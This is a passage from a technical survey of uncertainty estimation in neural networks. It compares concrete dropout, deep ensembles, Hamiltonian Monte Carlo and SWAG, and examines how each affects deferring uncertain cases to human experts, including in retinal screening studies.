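One reply to these objections is to fit the dropout rate p to the data. *Deep Insights*, a chapter of Gal's 2016 doctoral thesis, proves for linear regression that if p is also chosen to maximise the ELBO, it falls to zero as the amount of data goes to infinity. The dropout distribution then collapses to a point, as the exact posterior does.

Gal, Hron and Kendall (2017), in *Concrete Dropout*, turned this idea into a training method for deep networks. They call the fixed rate a "degeneracy", because the network can then reduce its epistemic uncertainty only by shrinking its weights, which it needs to fit the data. For each layer, their method adds the following penalty to the average loss:

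(1/N) · [ ½ l²(1 − p)‖M‖² − K·H(p) ].

Here N is the number of training cases, K the number of inputs to the layer, l a constant that sets the width of the prior, and H(p) the entropy of a switch that is off with probability p. The entropy term pulls p towards 0.5, but less strongly as N grows. Gradient methods cannot adjust p through an on-off switch, so concrete dropout replaces the switch with σ((logit(p) + logit(u))/t), where u is a random number between 0 and 1. With t = 0.1, the result is usually close to 0 or 1 but varies smoothly with p.

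Gal and colleagues tested concrete dropout on data from a noisy straight line, using three hidden layers of 1,024 units. As the data grew from 10 points to 10,000, the learned dropout rates fell from near 0.5 to between 0.2 and 0.4, and epistemic uncertainty fell too. Both changes are in the right direction, but the change in the rates is small. In the linear formula, it would divide the variance by between 1.5 and 4, while a thousandfold increase in data divides the exact variance in linear regression by about a thousand. Changes in the weights and the combined effect of several layers may shrink the variance further. Osband and colleagues note that concrete dropout has no guarantee of how fast it approaches exact inference.

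Concrete dropout's learned rates gave a higher test log likelihood than hand-tuned dropout on four of nine real regression datasets and a lower one on the other five. In a network that labels the pixels of road scenes, concrete dropout improved calibration and raised the accuracy measure from 67.2 to 67.4. Its clearest benefit is that it avoids a long search over dropout rates.

Maximising the ELBO can also select the wrong dropout rate. In an experiment in *Deep Insights*, at one setting of the noise level, the ELBO was highest at a rate of 0.5, although the test likelihood there was worse than with no dropout. The conflict disappeared with 50 million training points.

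### Tuning on held-out data

Practitioners can instead choose the dropout rate that gives held-out cases the highest likelihood, and repeat the search as the dataset grows. The best rate varies between tasks. *Practical Deep Learning with Bayesian Principles* (2019) reports that 0.1 worked best on CIFAR-10 but performed badly for a ResNet-18 on ImageNet, where the researchers used 0.05. In the linear formula, going from 0.1 to 0.05 halves every variance. *Calibration of Model Uncertainty for Dropout Variational Inference* (2020) suggests using a separate calibration set to adjust the rate after training, which takes less computation. This method is for Gaussian dropout, which multiplies units by random noise instead of switching them off.

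Held-out likelihood measures the whole prediction, so a dropout rate tuned on it may compensate for some other error in the model. As with tuning the Laplace prior, held-out likelihood also gives little information about cases unlike the held-out ones. In a small example in *Uncertainty Quantification in Machine Learning for Engineering Design and Health Prognostics* (2023), the training and validation losses levelled off after about 500 passes through the data, with no overfitting until 10,000. But the maps of uncertainty across the input space varied greatly with training length, dropout rate and architecture, so validation loss would not have determined which map to use for deferral.

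### Dropout as a score for ranking cases

Dropout may rank cases well even if its spread is not a posterior spread. *Uncertainty Quantification for Deep Neural Networks* (2022) tested dropout rates from 0.1 to 0.9 and measured average precision, which is high when wrong predictions get the highest uncertainty scores. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, the results hardly changed for rates up to 0.7. A possible reason is that, in the linear formula, changing p at fixed weights multiplies every logit variance by the same factor and leaves their order unchanged. *On the Importance of Strong Baselines* (2018) found that, under the same experimental conditions, dropout matched or beat several methods whose inventors had reported outperforming it.

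A stable ranking can still be wrong, as it is with the feature that was always zero in training, or in the gaps between clusters of data that Foong and colleagues' theorem covers. Tests of dropout in medical referral, discussed later, gave conflicting results.

With a fixed threshold, the dropout rate strongly affects how many cases the system defers to the expert. Suppose a system defers when the logit variance exceeds 1, and the sums of squared products are uniformly distributed between 0 and 10. It defers 10% of cases at a dropout rate of 0.1, 60% at 0.2 and 90% at 0.5. The deferral rate changes less when the threshold is on the probability. In the earlier example, increasing the dropout rate from 0.2 to 0.5 raises a logit variance of 1 to 4 and the deferral rate from 41% to 56%.

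Retraining on ten times as many records may not reduce the number of patients a clinic refers. If the model's weights have already settled and the dropout rate p stays the same, a system that defers on variance will refer about as many patients as before. One that defers on probability may refer fewer if the new records make the mean logits favor one class more strongly, but the part of the deferral rate due to dropout will remain. Setting the threshold to meet a target deferral rate removes the dependence on p, but the number of referrals will then fall only if the clinic lowers the target.

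## Deep ensembles compared with long-run sampling

The spread in a deep ensemble's predictions comes from differences between separately trained networks, whereas dropout produces spread by randomly disabling parts of one trained network. The ensemble's networks make similar predictions where the data determine the answer, but elsewhere their different starting weights can lead them to learn different functions.

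*Am I Confused or Is This Confusing?* (2025), which applies ensembles to El Niño, notes that for any convex loss, the loss of the averaged prediction is no higher than the members' average loss. Suppose two members assign probabilities of 0.9 and 0.3 to the true label. Their log losses are 0.11 and 1.20, which average 0.65, while the averaged probability of 0.6 has a loss of 0.51. This guarantee holds for any set of networks, so an ensemble's good test scores are not evidence that its spread matches the posterior's.

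### What the members are samples of

Training adjusts a network's weights to lower the loss until they reach a local minimum. Wild, Ghalebikesabi and colleagues (2023), in *A Rigorous Link between Deep Ensembles and (Variational) Bayesian Methods*, proved that the probability of an ensemble member ending at a given minimum equals the share of random starts that lead there. The posterior probability of a region depends instead on how well its networks fit the data, how plausible they are under the prior, and the region's volume.

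For example, suppose that 90% of starts lead to a solution that gives a patient a 0.95 probability of melanoma, and 10% lead to one that gives 0.35. If the posterior puts 60% of its weight on the first solution and 40% on the second, the posterior predictive is 0.71, and the system should defer to a doctor who is right 80% of the time. A very large ensemble would give 0.89 and keep the case. An ensemble of five has a 59% chance of missing the second solution, and all its members then give 0.95. An ensemble can also defer a case that the system should keep, if the starts favour a solution with low posterior probability.

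The theorem assumes countably many separate minima, while real networks have continuous sets of them. Wild and colleagues argue that the dependence on the starting weights remains in that case. Each ensemble member is also a single point, so the ensemble leaves out the uncertainty around each minimum.

Wild and colleagues also derived a version that does sample the posterior if training runs long enough. It adds a prior term and random noise to every training step. However, its test likelihood was better than the plain ensemble's on only four of eight regression datasets and worse on the other four. Wild and colleagues attribute this to the small number of members. In a toy problem with 2,000 minima and 20 members, each member stayed in the valley where it started, with or without the noise.

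A plain ensemble can match the posterior in a special case. *On the Epistemic Uncertainty of Overparametrized Neural Networks* (Rügamer, 2026) studies networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units. If the network has exactly as many units as are required to represent the true function, then with unlimited data the posterior shrinks to a set of parameter settings that differ only in the order of the units. The ensemble's distribution has the same form. But these settings all compute the same function, so the ensemble members always make the same predictions, and the match doesn't help in choosing which cases to defer.

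A network with spare units can split one unit's contribution among several units in infinitely many ways. The posterior then covers continuous surfaces of weights, which an ensemble does not fully represent. This does not affect deferral, because all the weights on these surfaces give the same predictions. The differences that affect deferral arise when data are limited and several functions remain plausible.

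### A reference run on a real image classifier

Measuring those differences requires a reference posterior, such as one sampled with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC). HMC treats the weights as the position of a particle sliding over a surface that is low where the posterior density is high. It gives the particle a random push, follows it for many small steps, and then accepts or rejects the end point to correct for the error caused by the step size.

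In *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?*, Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues (2021) ran HMC on a 20-layer network for CIFAR-10, using 512 of Google's TPU chips. They trained it on 40,960 photographs and left out data augmentation, the usual practice of randomly altering training images, because it has no clear meaning under Bayes' rule. Each sample took 70,248 steps, each using the whole training set. They ran three chains, discarded the first 50 samples of each and kept the next 240. The run needed more than 60 million passes through the data, compared with 25,000 for an ensemble of 50 networks.

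They then compared the predictions of methods that need less computation with those of HMC. Agreement is the share of test images on which a method and HMC choose the same label. Total variation is half the sum of the absolute differences between the probabilities they give each label, averaged over the images. The stochastic-gradient samplers in the table take noisy training steps on small batches of data and keep many of the resulting weight settings.

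| Method | Accuracy | Agreement with HMC | Total variation | Accuracy on corrupted images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HMC (one chain against the other two) | 89.6% | 94.0% | 0.074 | 70.9% |
| Single network | 83.4% | 85.5% | 0.190 | 71.0% |
| Mean-field inference | 86.5% | 88.8% | 0.136 | 75.4% |
| Ensemble of 50 | 88.5% | 91.5% | 0.115 | 77.0% |
| Langevin sampler (SGLD) | 89.3% | 91.5% | 0.110 | 78.8% |
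| Sampler with momentum (SGHMC) | 89.4% | 92.0% | 0.109 | 78.2% |
| SGHMC with cyclical step sizes | 89.6% | 92.7% | 0.099 | 76.4% |

The ensemble matched HMC more closely than mean-field inference did, although many researchers regard only mean-field inference as Bayesian. The stochastic-gradient samplers were slightly closer than the ensemble, but all the methods still differed noticeably from HMC. On any image, a method's top probability can differ from HMC's by at most the total variation for that image. With an average total variation of 0.115, many cases could therefore cross a threshold of 0.8 if their confidence is near it.

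### The best-calibrated methods were not the closest

The ensemble and mean-field inference were more confident than HMC, so with a fixed threshold they would generally defer fewer cases, and too few if HMC is the reference. But HMC was underconfident on the test images, as was every other method except the single network, which was very overconfident. Izmailov and colleagues found that the ensemble and mean-field inference were the best calibrated. SGLD and another sampler matched HMC's confidence more closely, so they were more underconfident than the ensemble and mean-field inference.

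This matters when the system decides whether to defer by comparing the model's confidence with a person's accuracy. Suppose that on some group of images HMC gives a confidence of 0.76, an ensemble gives 0.83, and both are right 84% of the time. If the expert is right 80% of the time, the system using HMC defers these images and loses four percentage points of accuracy on them, while the system using the ensemble keeps them. The ensemble leads to the better decision, although it is further from the posterior, because its extra confidence happens to cancel an error in the model and prior.

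The result doesn't show that the ensemble would choose better cases to defer at a given rate. HMC was more accurate on all the images, and Izmailov and colleagues did not compare how well each method's confidence scores ranked its mistakes. An organisation that sets its threshold by a target rate would remove much of the effect of HMC's underconfidence and could still benefit from a better ranking.

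### Corrupted images

Izmailov and colleagues also tested the networks on photographs altered by 16 kinds of corruption at five intensities. HMC did surprisingly badly, with an average accuracy no better than a single network's and about eight points below SGLD's. At high intensities, the single network beat the average of all 720 HMC samples.

They attribute this to the quality of the individual samples. HMC draws typical weight settings from the posterior, and these fit the data less well than the settings that ordinary training finds. Averaging the samples more than makes up for this on clean images, but not on corrupted ones. In a smaller experiment on handwritten digits with heavy noise, single HMC samples were correct about 20% of the time, compared with about 60% for ordinary networks. HMC caught up when the researchers sharpened the posterior to concentrate it on the best-fitting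 weights.

Izmailov and colleagues suggest that when an approximate method does well on corrupted data, it may be a poor approximation. The table partly supports this. SGHMC with cyclical step sizes was closer to HMC than SGLD was, and it was less accurate on corrupted images. But mean-field inference was both further from HMC and less accurate on those images than the ensemble.

A deferral system can tolerate low accuracy if the model's confidence falls too, because the system then passes the difficult images to a person. This safeguard is unreliable with HMC, whose calibration error on corrupted images was sometimes lower and sometimes higher than that of other methods. HMC was better than the ensemble at detecting images of an entirely different kind, with an 88% chance of giving a familiar photograph more confidence than a house number, against 85% for the ensemble. A system built on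 HMC might therefore pass a house number to a person but keep a corrupted photograph of a cat that it misclassifies.

### Did the chains explore the posterior?

These conclusions depend on the HMC samples representing the exact posterior. Izmailov and colleagues checked this with a statistic that compares variation across chains with variation within each chain, and is close to 1 if the chains sample the same distribution. It was below 1.1 for about 91% of the predicted probabilities on CIFAR-10, but very large for some of the weights. They found no evidence of a problem in the predictions, though they acknowledge that no test can rule out an undiscovered region containing most of the posterior probability. The labels predicted by one chain also differed from those of the other two on 6% of the test images, so small differences between methods in the table mean little.

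*On Local Posterior Structure in Deep Ensembles* (Jordahn, Jensen et al., 2025) notes that later researchers have questioned whether the chains fully explored the posterior. Some of what the chains miss has no effect on predictions. Rügamer showed that, under certain smoothness conditions, a single chain almost never moves between weight settings that differ only in the numbering of the units, and these settings make identical predictions.

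Missing a different function is more serious, and HMC may do this even on small problems. In *The Architecture and Evaluation of Bayesian Neural Networks*, Sheinkman and Wade (2025) fitted a noisy one-dimensional curve with networks of up to 2,000 hidden units. HMC predicted the curve more accurately than mean-field inference, but its intervals were too narrow in the wide networks. Outside the range of the training data, the intervals contained almost none of the true values. Sheinkman and Wade suspect that the chains moved too slowly between regions of the posterior. A system that used the variance to decide when to defer would have kept nearly all of these cases. If a reference run's intervals are too narrow, an approximation that looks over-dispersed by comparison may have the right width.

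### Averaging can make a system defer too often

An ensemble can be underconfident even if every member is calibrated. Jordahn and colleagues credit this observation to Wu and Gales, and it follows from a short argument:

1. The top probability of an average is never higher than the average of the members' top probabilities, and it is lower if the members disagree about the label.
2. If the members are calibrated, their average confidence equals their average accuracy.
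3. The ensemble is usually more accurate than its average member.

The ensemble's confidence is therefore no higher than its members' accuracy, but the ensemble is usually more accurate than its members. Its confidence falls short of its accuracy by the gain in accuracy from averaging plus the average of Franc and Paplham's epistemic score, which measures exactly the drop in the first step.

In an extreme example, a five-member ensemble predicts one of two equally common labels. Each member always predicts with a confidence of 0.8 and is right 80% of the time, independently of the others.

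| Members that agree | Share of cases | Stated probability | Actual accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 33% | 0.80 | 99.9% |
| 4 | 42% | 0.68 | 98.5% |
| 3 | 26% | 0.56 | 80.0% |

When the expert is right 75% of the time, the system should defer no cases. A single ensemble member would keep every case, but the full ensemble defers 67% of them, which adds 11 mistakes per 100 cases. The ensemble still ranks the cases correctly, so a lower threshold would eliminate all the extra mistakes.

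Members trained on the same data make many of the same mistakes, so the effect is smaller in practice. In the CIFAR-10 comparison, a single network was right on 83.4% of images and the ensemble on 88.5%. If the members had been calibrated, the ensemble's average confidence would have been at least five points too low. But they were overconfident, which offset most of this gap. A team that applies temperature scaling to each member before averaging removes the offset and may send the expert too many cases. Scaling the averaged prediction instead avoids this.

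### Larger networks can disagree less

The second bias lowers the deferral rate, mainly in systems that defer when the members disagree. Kirsch (2024), in *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles*, starts from a simple case in which each member is itself an ensemble. As these inner ensembles grow, their averages converge and the disagreement between them disappears. If each contains M independent networks, the variance between their averages is 1/M of the variance between single networks.

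Kirsch divided 24 networks trained on CIFAR-10 into groups and averaged the predictions within each group. As the group size increased from one network to 12, the mutual information between the groups fell on photographs of house numbers and became less useful for distinguishing those photographs from CIFAR-10 images. Part of the decline may come from having only two groups to compare at the largest size.

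Something similar happens when individual networks get wider. In ensembles of ten small networks trained on handwritten digits, mutual information, which measures disagreement among the networks, fell as the hidden layers grew. It fell on both familiar and unfamiliar images, while accuracy hardly changed. The ensembles became slightly better at telling pictures of clothing from digits, so less disagreement did not make the ranking of images worse. Kirsch cites other work in which detection of unfamiliar images became much worse for similar networks on CIFAR-10.

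A fixed threshold on disagreement can fail in either case. In the earlier example, the system defers the half of cases with a logit variance above 4.5. A wider network that reduced every variance by 30% would lower the deferral rate to 29%, although it might make just as many mistakes.

Kirsch suggests that a wide network already averages over many smaller ones inside it. To test this, he trained masks that cut ten smaller networks out of one wide network, and these disagreed nearly as much as ten separately trained networks. However, the training rewarded the masks for producing different networks, so it may have created some of the disagreement. Kirsch acknowledges that the experiment does not prove the explanation.

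He also split pre-trained image classifiers into members that each saw part of the picture, and used their disagreement to decide which images to reject. For the ResNet models, this gave better accuracy on the kept images than using the original network's entropy. After temperature scaling, the advantage remained only among the least uncertain images.

None of these experiments includes a reference posterior, so they don't show how much of the disagreement should have disappeared. A wider network is a different model, and its exact posterior may be narrower too. But the exact posterior of a very wide network approaches that of a Gaussian process, which normally remains uncertain away from the data, so an ensemble whose disagreement vanished there would underestimate the uncertainty.

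### Adding spread around each member

An ensemble ignores the uncertainty within each valley, so an obvious way to try to improve it is to put a small posterior around every member. Jordahn and colleagues tested this on two datasets of photographs, one of film reviews and one of molecules. They trained each network 30 times and built ensembles of up to 20 members. Around each member they placed a last-layer Laplace approximation, a more flexible version of it, or SWAG. They also tried replacing each member with an average of its weights over further training, without adding any spread.

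The table gives each method's average rank by the log probability it assigned to the correct answers. The best possible rank is 1 and the worst is 5.

| Method | 1 member | 5 members | 20 members |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain networks | 4.6 | 2.7 | 2.2 |
| Averaged weights, no added spread | 3.5 | 2.6 | 2.6 |
| SWAG | 1.4 | 2.4 | 3.1 |
| Last-layer Laplace | 3.1 | 3.5 | 3.4 |
| Flexible Laplace | 2.4 | 3.8 | 3.6 |

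The added spread helped single networks but generally harmed large ensembles, and drawing more samples did not change this. On the two photograph datasets, shrinking the added spread improved the predictions in all but one of the cases tested. A plausible reason is that the ensembles were underconfident, because the researchers had tuned the spread to suit each member on its own. The extra spread moves the averaged probabilities towards 0.5, so a large ensemble with a fixed threshold would defer to humans more often than it should.

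In large ensembles, the added spread slightly improved recognition of unfamiliar inputs but usually worsened predictions on familiar ones. Jordahn and colleagues recommend a last-layer Laplace approximation if memory allows only a few members, and a plain ensemble otherwise. They also note that all three approximations are crude, so a more accurate description of each valley might still help.

### Sampling at about the cost of training

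Sommer and Rügamer (2026), in *The Time for Sampling Is Now!*, argue that sampling can now provide that description with a reasonable amount of computation. The methods they favour first train an ensemble and then start a sampling chain from each member. Many of these methods use small batches of data and skip HMC's accept-or-reject step. They say the sampling now takes about as long as the initial training, down from 10 or 100 times as long.

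Their own demonstration is small. On a regression dataset about aerofoils, with three hidden layers of 16 units, one chain of 1,000 samples predicted as well as an ensemble of 35 networks and took less time. For larger models they collect results from other papers:

| Model and task | Weights sampled | Measure | Alternative | Sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 11 million | Log probability (higher is better) | −0.30 (ensemble) | −0.26 |
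| Vision transformer, Imagenette photographs | 22 million | Log probability (higher is better) | −0.99 (ensemble) | −0.77 |
| Wide convolutional network, CIFAR-10 | 73 million | Calibration error (lower is better) | 0.014 (averaged weights) | 0.005 |
| Llama 3 language model | 218 million of 8 billion | Detection of unfamiliar inputs (higher is better) | 0.80 (ordinary training) | 0.95 |

The first two rows are the most informative because they compare sampling with an ensemble. Accuracy rose by one point in the first and not at all in the second, so most of the benefit was in the probabilities, which deferral depends on. The other two rows compare sampling with weaker methods, and in the last one sampling slightly worsened the model's predictions of English text. Sommer and Rügamer selected these examples to support a position, and none measures a deferral rate or an accuracy-coverage curve.

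The two methods require similar amounts of computation only during training. Each prediction from long-run sampling requires running the network once for every stored sample, which can take up to 1,000 times as much computation as using a single network. This would be more practical for a clinic with a few hundred scans a day than for a platform that screens millions of posts. Most applications so far have involved networks with millions of weights. For models with billions, Sommer and Rügamer propose sampling only a small part of the network. They also concede that nobody can guarantee convergence with a realistic amount of computation. A team that adopts these samplers would still need to check the predicted probabilities against outcomes before setting a deferral threshold.

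## Two eye-screening studies

Eye screening is a useful test of these approximations because specialists have graded hundreds of thousands of retinal photographs. Researchers can set aside the most uncertain photographs, as a clinic would, and count the model's mistakes on the rest. Two studies that did this reached opposite results for Monte Carlo dropout. It was among the best methods for choosing which cases to defer in one study, but in the other, accuracy fell as the system deferred more cases.

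### The diabetic retinopathy benchmark

Diabetic retinopathy is damage to the retina that can lead to blindness. In *Benchmarking Bayesian Deep Learning on Diabetic Retinopathy Detection Tasks*, Band, Rudner and colleagues (2022) trained networks to detect it in photographs from EyePACS, a US collection. They used 35,126 photographs for training and 42,670 for testing. A medical expert had graded each one from 0 (no disease) to 4 (the most advanced stage). The networks had to separate grades 0 and 1 from grades 2 to 4, for which guidelines recommend a visit to an ophthalmologist. About 19% of the test photographs are in the higher group, and some of the grades are wrong.

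Two further tests changed the kind of photograph:

- In the country shift, networks trained on EyePACS classified 2,929 photographs from APTOS, an Indian collection with different patients, different cameras and more visual defects.
- In the severity shift, the networks saw only grades 0 to 2 in training and then classified 3,524 photographs with grades 3 and 4.

All the networks were ResNet-50s. Band and colleagues tested a single ordinary network, Monte Carlo dropout, a deep ensemble of three networks and four kinds of variational inference. The four kinds were mean-field inference, a radial version of it that draws the weights differently to make training less noisy, rank-1 inference, in which only a few multipliers of each weight matrix are random, and function-space inference, which is explained below. They also built ensembles of three from each Bayesian method. Each Bayesian network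 averaged five samples per photograph, and most results are means over six runs.

The mean-field networks were an imperfect test of the textbook method because the researchers modified it to stabilise training. They reduced the weight of the penalty term and centred the prior on the fitted distribution, so that the penalty affected only the widths.

They ranked the test photographs by the entropy of the averaged prediction, deferred the most uncertain share to an imaginary specialist, and measured the model's accuracy on the rest. The area under the accuracy-coverage curve averages this accuracy over all deferral rates. Because the test fixes the deferral rate in advance, only the order of the photographs matters.

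The table gives results for the American photographs. The last column, calculated from the accuracies, is the share of the model's mistakes that fall in the deferred half. Deferring at random would give 50%.

| Method | Accuracy, none deferred | 50% deferred | 70% deferred | Area under curve | Mistakes deferred at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 88.6% | 95.9% | 96.5% | 94.9% | 82% |
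| Mean-field inference | 85.7% | 94.5% | 95.9% | 93.7% | 81% |
| Function-space inference | 89.8% | 96.4% | 97.2% | 95.9% | 82% |
| Dropout | 90.9% | 97.4% | 98.1% | 96.8% | 86% |
| Deep ensemble | 90.3% | 97.2% | 97.9% | 96.5% | 86% |
| Ensemble of mean-field networks | 87.8% | 95.4% | 96.7% | 94.8% | 81% |
| Ensemble of dropout networks | 91.6% | 97.8% | 98.4% | 97.3% | 87% |

Dropout was the best single-network method at every deferral rate shown. Much of its lead came from making fewer mistakes before any deferral, when it was already 2.3 points ahead of the ordinary network. The methods differed less in how well they identified their own mistakes.

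### Photographs from another country

The ranking changed on the Indian photographs:

| Method | Accuracy, none deferred | 50% deferred | 70% deferred | Area under curve | Mistakes deferred at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 86.2% | 87.6% | 85.4% | 87.3% | 55% |
| Mean-field inference | 84.1% | 92.1% | 92.7% | 90.5% | 75% |
| Function-space inference | 87.6% | 90.7% | 89.8% | 90.6% | 63% |
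| Dropout | 86.8% | 88.1% | 88.2% | 88.9% | 55% |
| Deep ensemble | 87.5% | 92.4% | 90.1% | 91.0% | 70% |
| Ensemble of mean-field networks | 87.0% | 93.7% | 94.0% | 92.4% | 76% |
| Ensemble of dropout networks | 87.6% | 88.0% | 87.7% | 89.0% | 52% |

The ensemble of dropout networks had been the best method on American photographs, but it now selected patients for referral hardly better than chance. If a clinic had used it to send half of its patients to a specialist, accuracy on the rest would have risen by 0.4 points. Mean-field inference had the lowest accuracy in the table before deferral, but the same amount of deferral raised its accuracy by eight points.

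A deployed system might have done worse than these figures suggest. With dropout and with the single network, an Indian photograph had only a 38% chance of getting a higher entropy than an American one. With mean-field inference, the chance was 51%. Dropout and the single network were therefore more confident on the Indian photographs, although they made more mistakes on them. A system using either one, with a threshold set on American data, would probably have deferred a smaller share of the Indian patients. The benchmark does not measure this error because it defers the same share of every test set.

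The problem did not show up in the AUC, the usual measure of diagnostic accuracy, which is the chance that a diseased eye gets a higher probability of disease than a healthy one. Without deferral, dropout's AUC was 94.0% on the Indian photographs and 91.4% on the American ones. Nearly every method also met the British health service's minimum standard on the Indian photographs, while only the dropout methods met it on the American ones.

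As the deferral rate rose from zero to 50% and then 70%, dropout's AUC on the kept Indian photographs fell from 94.0% to 87.4% and then 65.3%. The single network's AUC fell to 55.4%. Band and colleagues conclude that deferring by uncertainty actively harmed performance for most methods. The accuracies support a milder conclusion, since only the single network's accuracy ended clearly below where it started.

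The two measures can diverge because deferral changes which eyes remain. Suppose a model keeps 84 healthy eyes and 16 diseased ones. It classifies all the healthy eyes and two of the diseased ones correctly, but gives the other 14 the same very low probability of disease as the healthy eyes. Its accuracy is 86%, but its AUC is only 56%. These figures are close to the single network's at 70% deferral, so that network's remaining mistakes may have been mostly missed disease. That would be the worst outcome for a screening service, because no specialist would look at those eyes.

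To check whether the mix of grades explained the failure, Band and colleagues resampled the Indian photographs to match the American proportions. Deferral at high rates was still much worse than on the American photographs. They suggest that differences in cameras or patients are responsible, but no experiment separates the two. Weakening one smoothing step in image preparation also raised the deep ensemble's AUC at 70% deferral from 67.4% to 82.2%, a larger change than many of the differences between methods.

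### More severe disease than in training

In the severity shift, dropout was again clearly ahead:

| Method | Accuracy, none deferred | 50% deferred | 70% deferred | Area under curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 74.4% | 93.2% | 98.6% | 90.4% |
| Mean-field inference | 71.5% | 86.7% | 94.1% | 86.5% |
| Function-space inference | 68.6% | 88.5% | 99.6% | 87.2% |
| Dropout | 86.4% | 99.5% | 100.0% | 97.1% |
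| Deep ensemble | 74.5% | 89.8% | 97.0% | 89.3% |

Every photograph in this test shows severe disease, so accuracy is the share of them that the model labels as diseased. A model that called every eye diseased would score 100%, so part of dropout's lead may come from a greater tendency to predict disease.

Band and colleagues attribute dropout's result to its use of epistemic uncertainty, which a single network cannot represent. The deep ensemble's results are evidence against this explanation. The ensemble also represents epistemic uncertainty, and it was as accurate as the single network before any deferral, but it was less accurate at both deferral rates. The benchmark also doesn't include a network trained with dropout but run without it, so it cannot separate the benefit of dropout training from that of averaging predictions.

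### How the tuning data changed the ranking

For these results, the researchers chose each method's settings, such as the learning rate and the dropout rate, by the AUC on held-out American photographs. They then chose the settings again by the area under the accuracy-coverage curve, using a validation set that gave equal weight to American photographs and to 733 extra Indian ones. None of the networks trained on the Indian photographs. The table gives the area under the accuracy-coverage curve on the Indian test set.

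| Method | Tuned on American photographs | Tuned on both |
|---|---|---|
| Single network | 87.3% | 88.2% |
| Dropout | 88.9% | 90.8% |
| Deep ensemble | 91.0% | 90.7% |
| Mean-field inference | 90.5% | 89.9% |
| Function-space inference | 90.6% | 92.9% |
| Ensemble of rank-1 networks | 92.8% | 90.9% |
| Ensemble of radial networks | 80.8% | 94.6% |

After a little local tuning, the ensemble of radial networks went from last of twelve methods to first, and the ensemble of rank-1 networks lost its lead. A clinic that chose its method from the left-hand column would have rejected the radial ensemble.

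Both the data and the criterion changed, so the comparison does not show which mattered. The criterion probably explains much of the jump for the radial networks. AUC does not depend on where the boundary between "healthy" and "diseased" is set, and with the first choice of settings, the radial networks classified only 74% of American photographs correctly, fewer than the 81% that calling every eye healthy would have got right. The second choice raised the accuracy of a single radial network to 86%.

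### Later results on retinal photographs

Function-space inference comes from Rudner, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Tractable Function-Space Variational Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks*. The ELBO's usual penalty term compares the fitted distribution over weights with the prior. The function-space method compares the predictions that they imply:

1. It linearises the network around the mean weights, as linearised Laplace does, to get a Gaussian over the outputs.
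2. It draws sets of extra inputs, called context points, and calculates the KL divergence between the fitted and prior distributions of the outputs at those points.
3. It uses the largest of these divergences as the penalty in training.

The prior is very uncertain at the context points, so the penalty pushes the network to be uncertain about inputs that resemble them. How well the network detects unfamiliar inputs depends on the choice of points. Networks trained on CIFAR-10 gave a house number a higher uncertainty score than a familiar photograph 94.8% of the time when the context points were random single-colour images, and 98.1% of the time when they were photographs from CIFAR-100.

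Rudner and colleagues say that only dropout outperformed their method, function-space inference, on the country shift. This claim fits the results on the American photographs better than those on the Indian ones. In the benchmark's tables, function-space inference beat dropout on the Indian photographs after deferral, and mean-field inference beat both.

The benchmark's ResNet-50s are no longer typical. Recent studies often take a large network pre-trained on many images, freeze it, and fit only a small final layer. *Uncertainty-Aware Last-Layer Adaptation of RETFound for Referable Diabetic Retinopathy Screening* (Mardhani, 2026) did this with RETFound, a network pre-trained on retinal images. The study fitted a variational last layer to DDR, another public collection, and compared scores at a deferral rate of 20%. Without deferral, the model missed 129 diseased eyes and raised 307 false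 alarms across 1,878 photographs.

| Score used to defer 20% | Diseased eyes missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy of the average | 72 | 194 |
| Variance of the samples | 75 | 224 |
| Mutual information | 83 | 223 |

Newer features did not remove the problem of moving between collections. Mardhani also used APTOS to train a last layer whose uncertainty was designed to grow with distance from the training data, then applied it unchanged to DDR. Without deferral, it missed 616 diseased eyes. Deferring the 20% of cases with the highest entropy left 519 missed, more than the roughly 493 expected from deferring 20% at random.

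### Glaucoma screening with very few positive cases

In 2025, Anna Wundram and Christian Baumgartner tested whether uncertainty estimates could replace learning to defer in screening for glaucoma, which gradually destroys nerve fibres in the eye. Their study, *Is Uncertainty Quantification a Viable Alternative to Learned Deferral?*, used 101,442 photographs, of which only about 3% show glaucoma. They kept a tenth of the photographs for testing, including roughly 300 that show the disease.

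They compared five uncertainty methods, all built on a ResNet50: the probability from a single network, a deep ensemble, dropout, a variational network and SWAG. For every method except the single network, they drew ten samples per photograph and used the variance of the ten softmax outputs as the deferral score.

SWAG needs only one training run. Near the end of training, the weights keep moving because each step uses a different small batch of data. SWAG averages the weights over these steps and uses the average as the centre of a Gaussian. It estimates the covariance from how the weights vary over the same steps, combining each weight's own variance with a low-rank term for the main directions in which the weights move together. The Gaussian's spread therefore depends on how far the weights move, which depends on the step size as well as the data, and it is not guaranteed to match the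 posterior.

The study also included two learned-deferral methods that add "defer" to the possible labels. One trains everything together, and the other trains a small second network on an ensemble's outputs. The table gives each method's results without deferral.

| Method | AUC | Healthy eyes classified correctly | Glaucoma detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble | 0.852 | 97.6% | 49.4% |
| Single network | 0.810 | 93.8% | 53.2% |
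| SWAG | 0.838 | 84.8% | 70.5% |
| Variational network | 0.799 | 95.8% | 39.0% |
| Dropout | 0.827 | 88.5% | 64.6% |
| Learned deferral, one stage | 0.836 | 85.0% | 64.3% |
| Learned deferral, two stages | 0.818 | 98.1% | 44.2% |

Wundram and Baumgartner measured performance by balanced accuracy, the average of the last two columns, on the photographs each system kept. As the deferral rate rose, balanced accuracy rose for the single network, the variational network and SWAG, but fell steadily with dropout. The two learned-deferral methods improved at first, then began to get worse at deferral rates of about 15% for one and 40% for the other. The two-stage method mostly deferred eyes with glaucoma, whether or not it would have classified them correctly.

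The variational network's variances were so small that separating the cases would have required changing the threshold in the fourth or fifth decimal place. Small variances are expected, because a mean-field approximation usually makes the spread too narrow. A clinic can still separate the cases by choosing the threshold that gives a target deferral rate, unless many scores are tied.

The other methods' scores also clustered near zero, which Wundram and Baumgartner take as a sign of overconfidence. But near-zero variance does not imply overconfidence, because variance is also zero when every sample gives a probability of 50%, as with lesion A in the first section.

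### Corrupted photographs and a new camera

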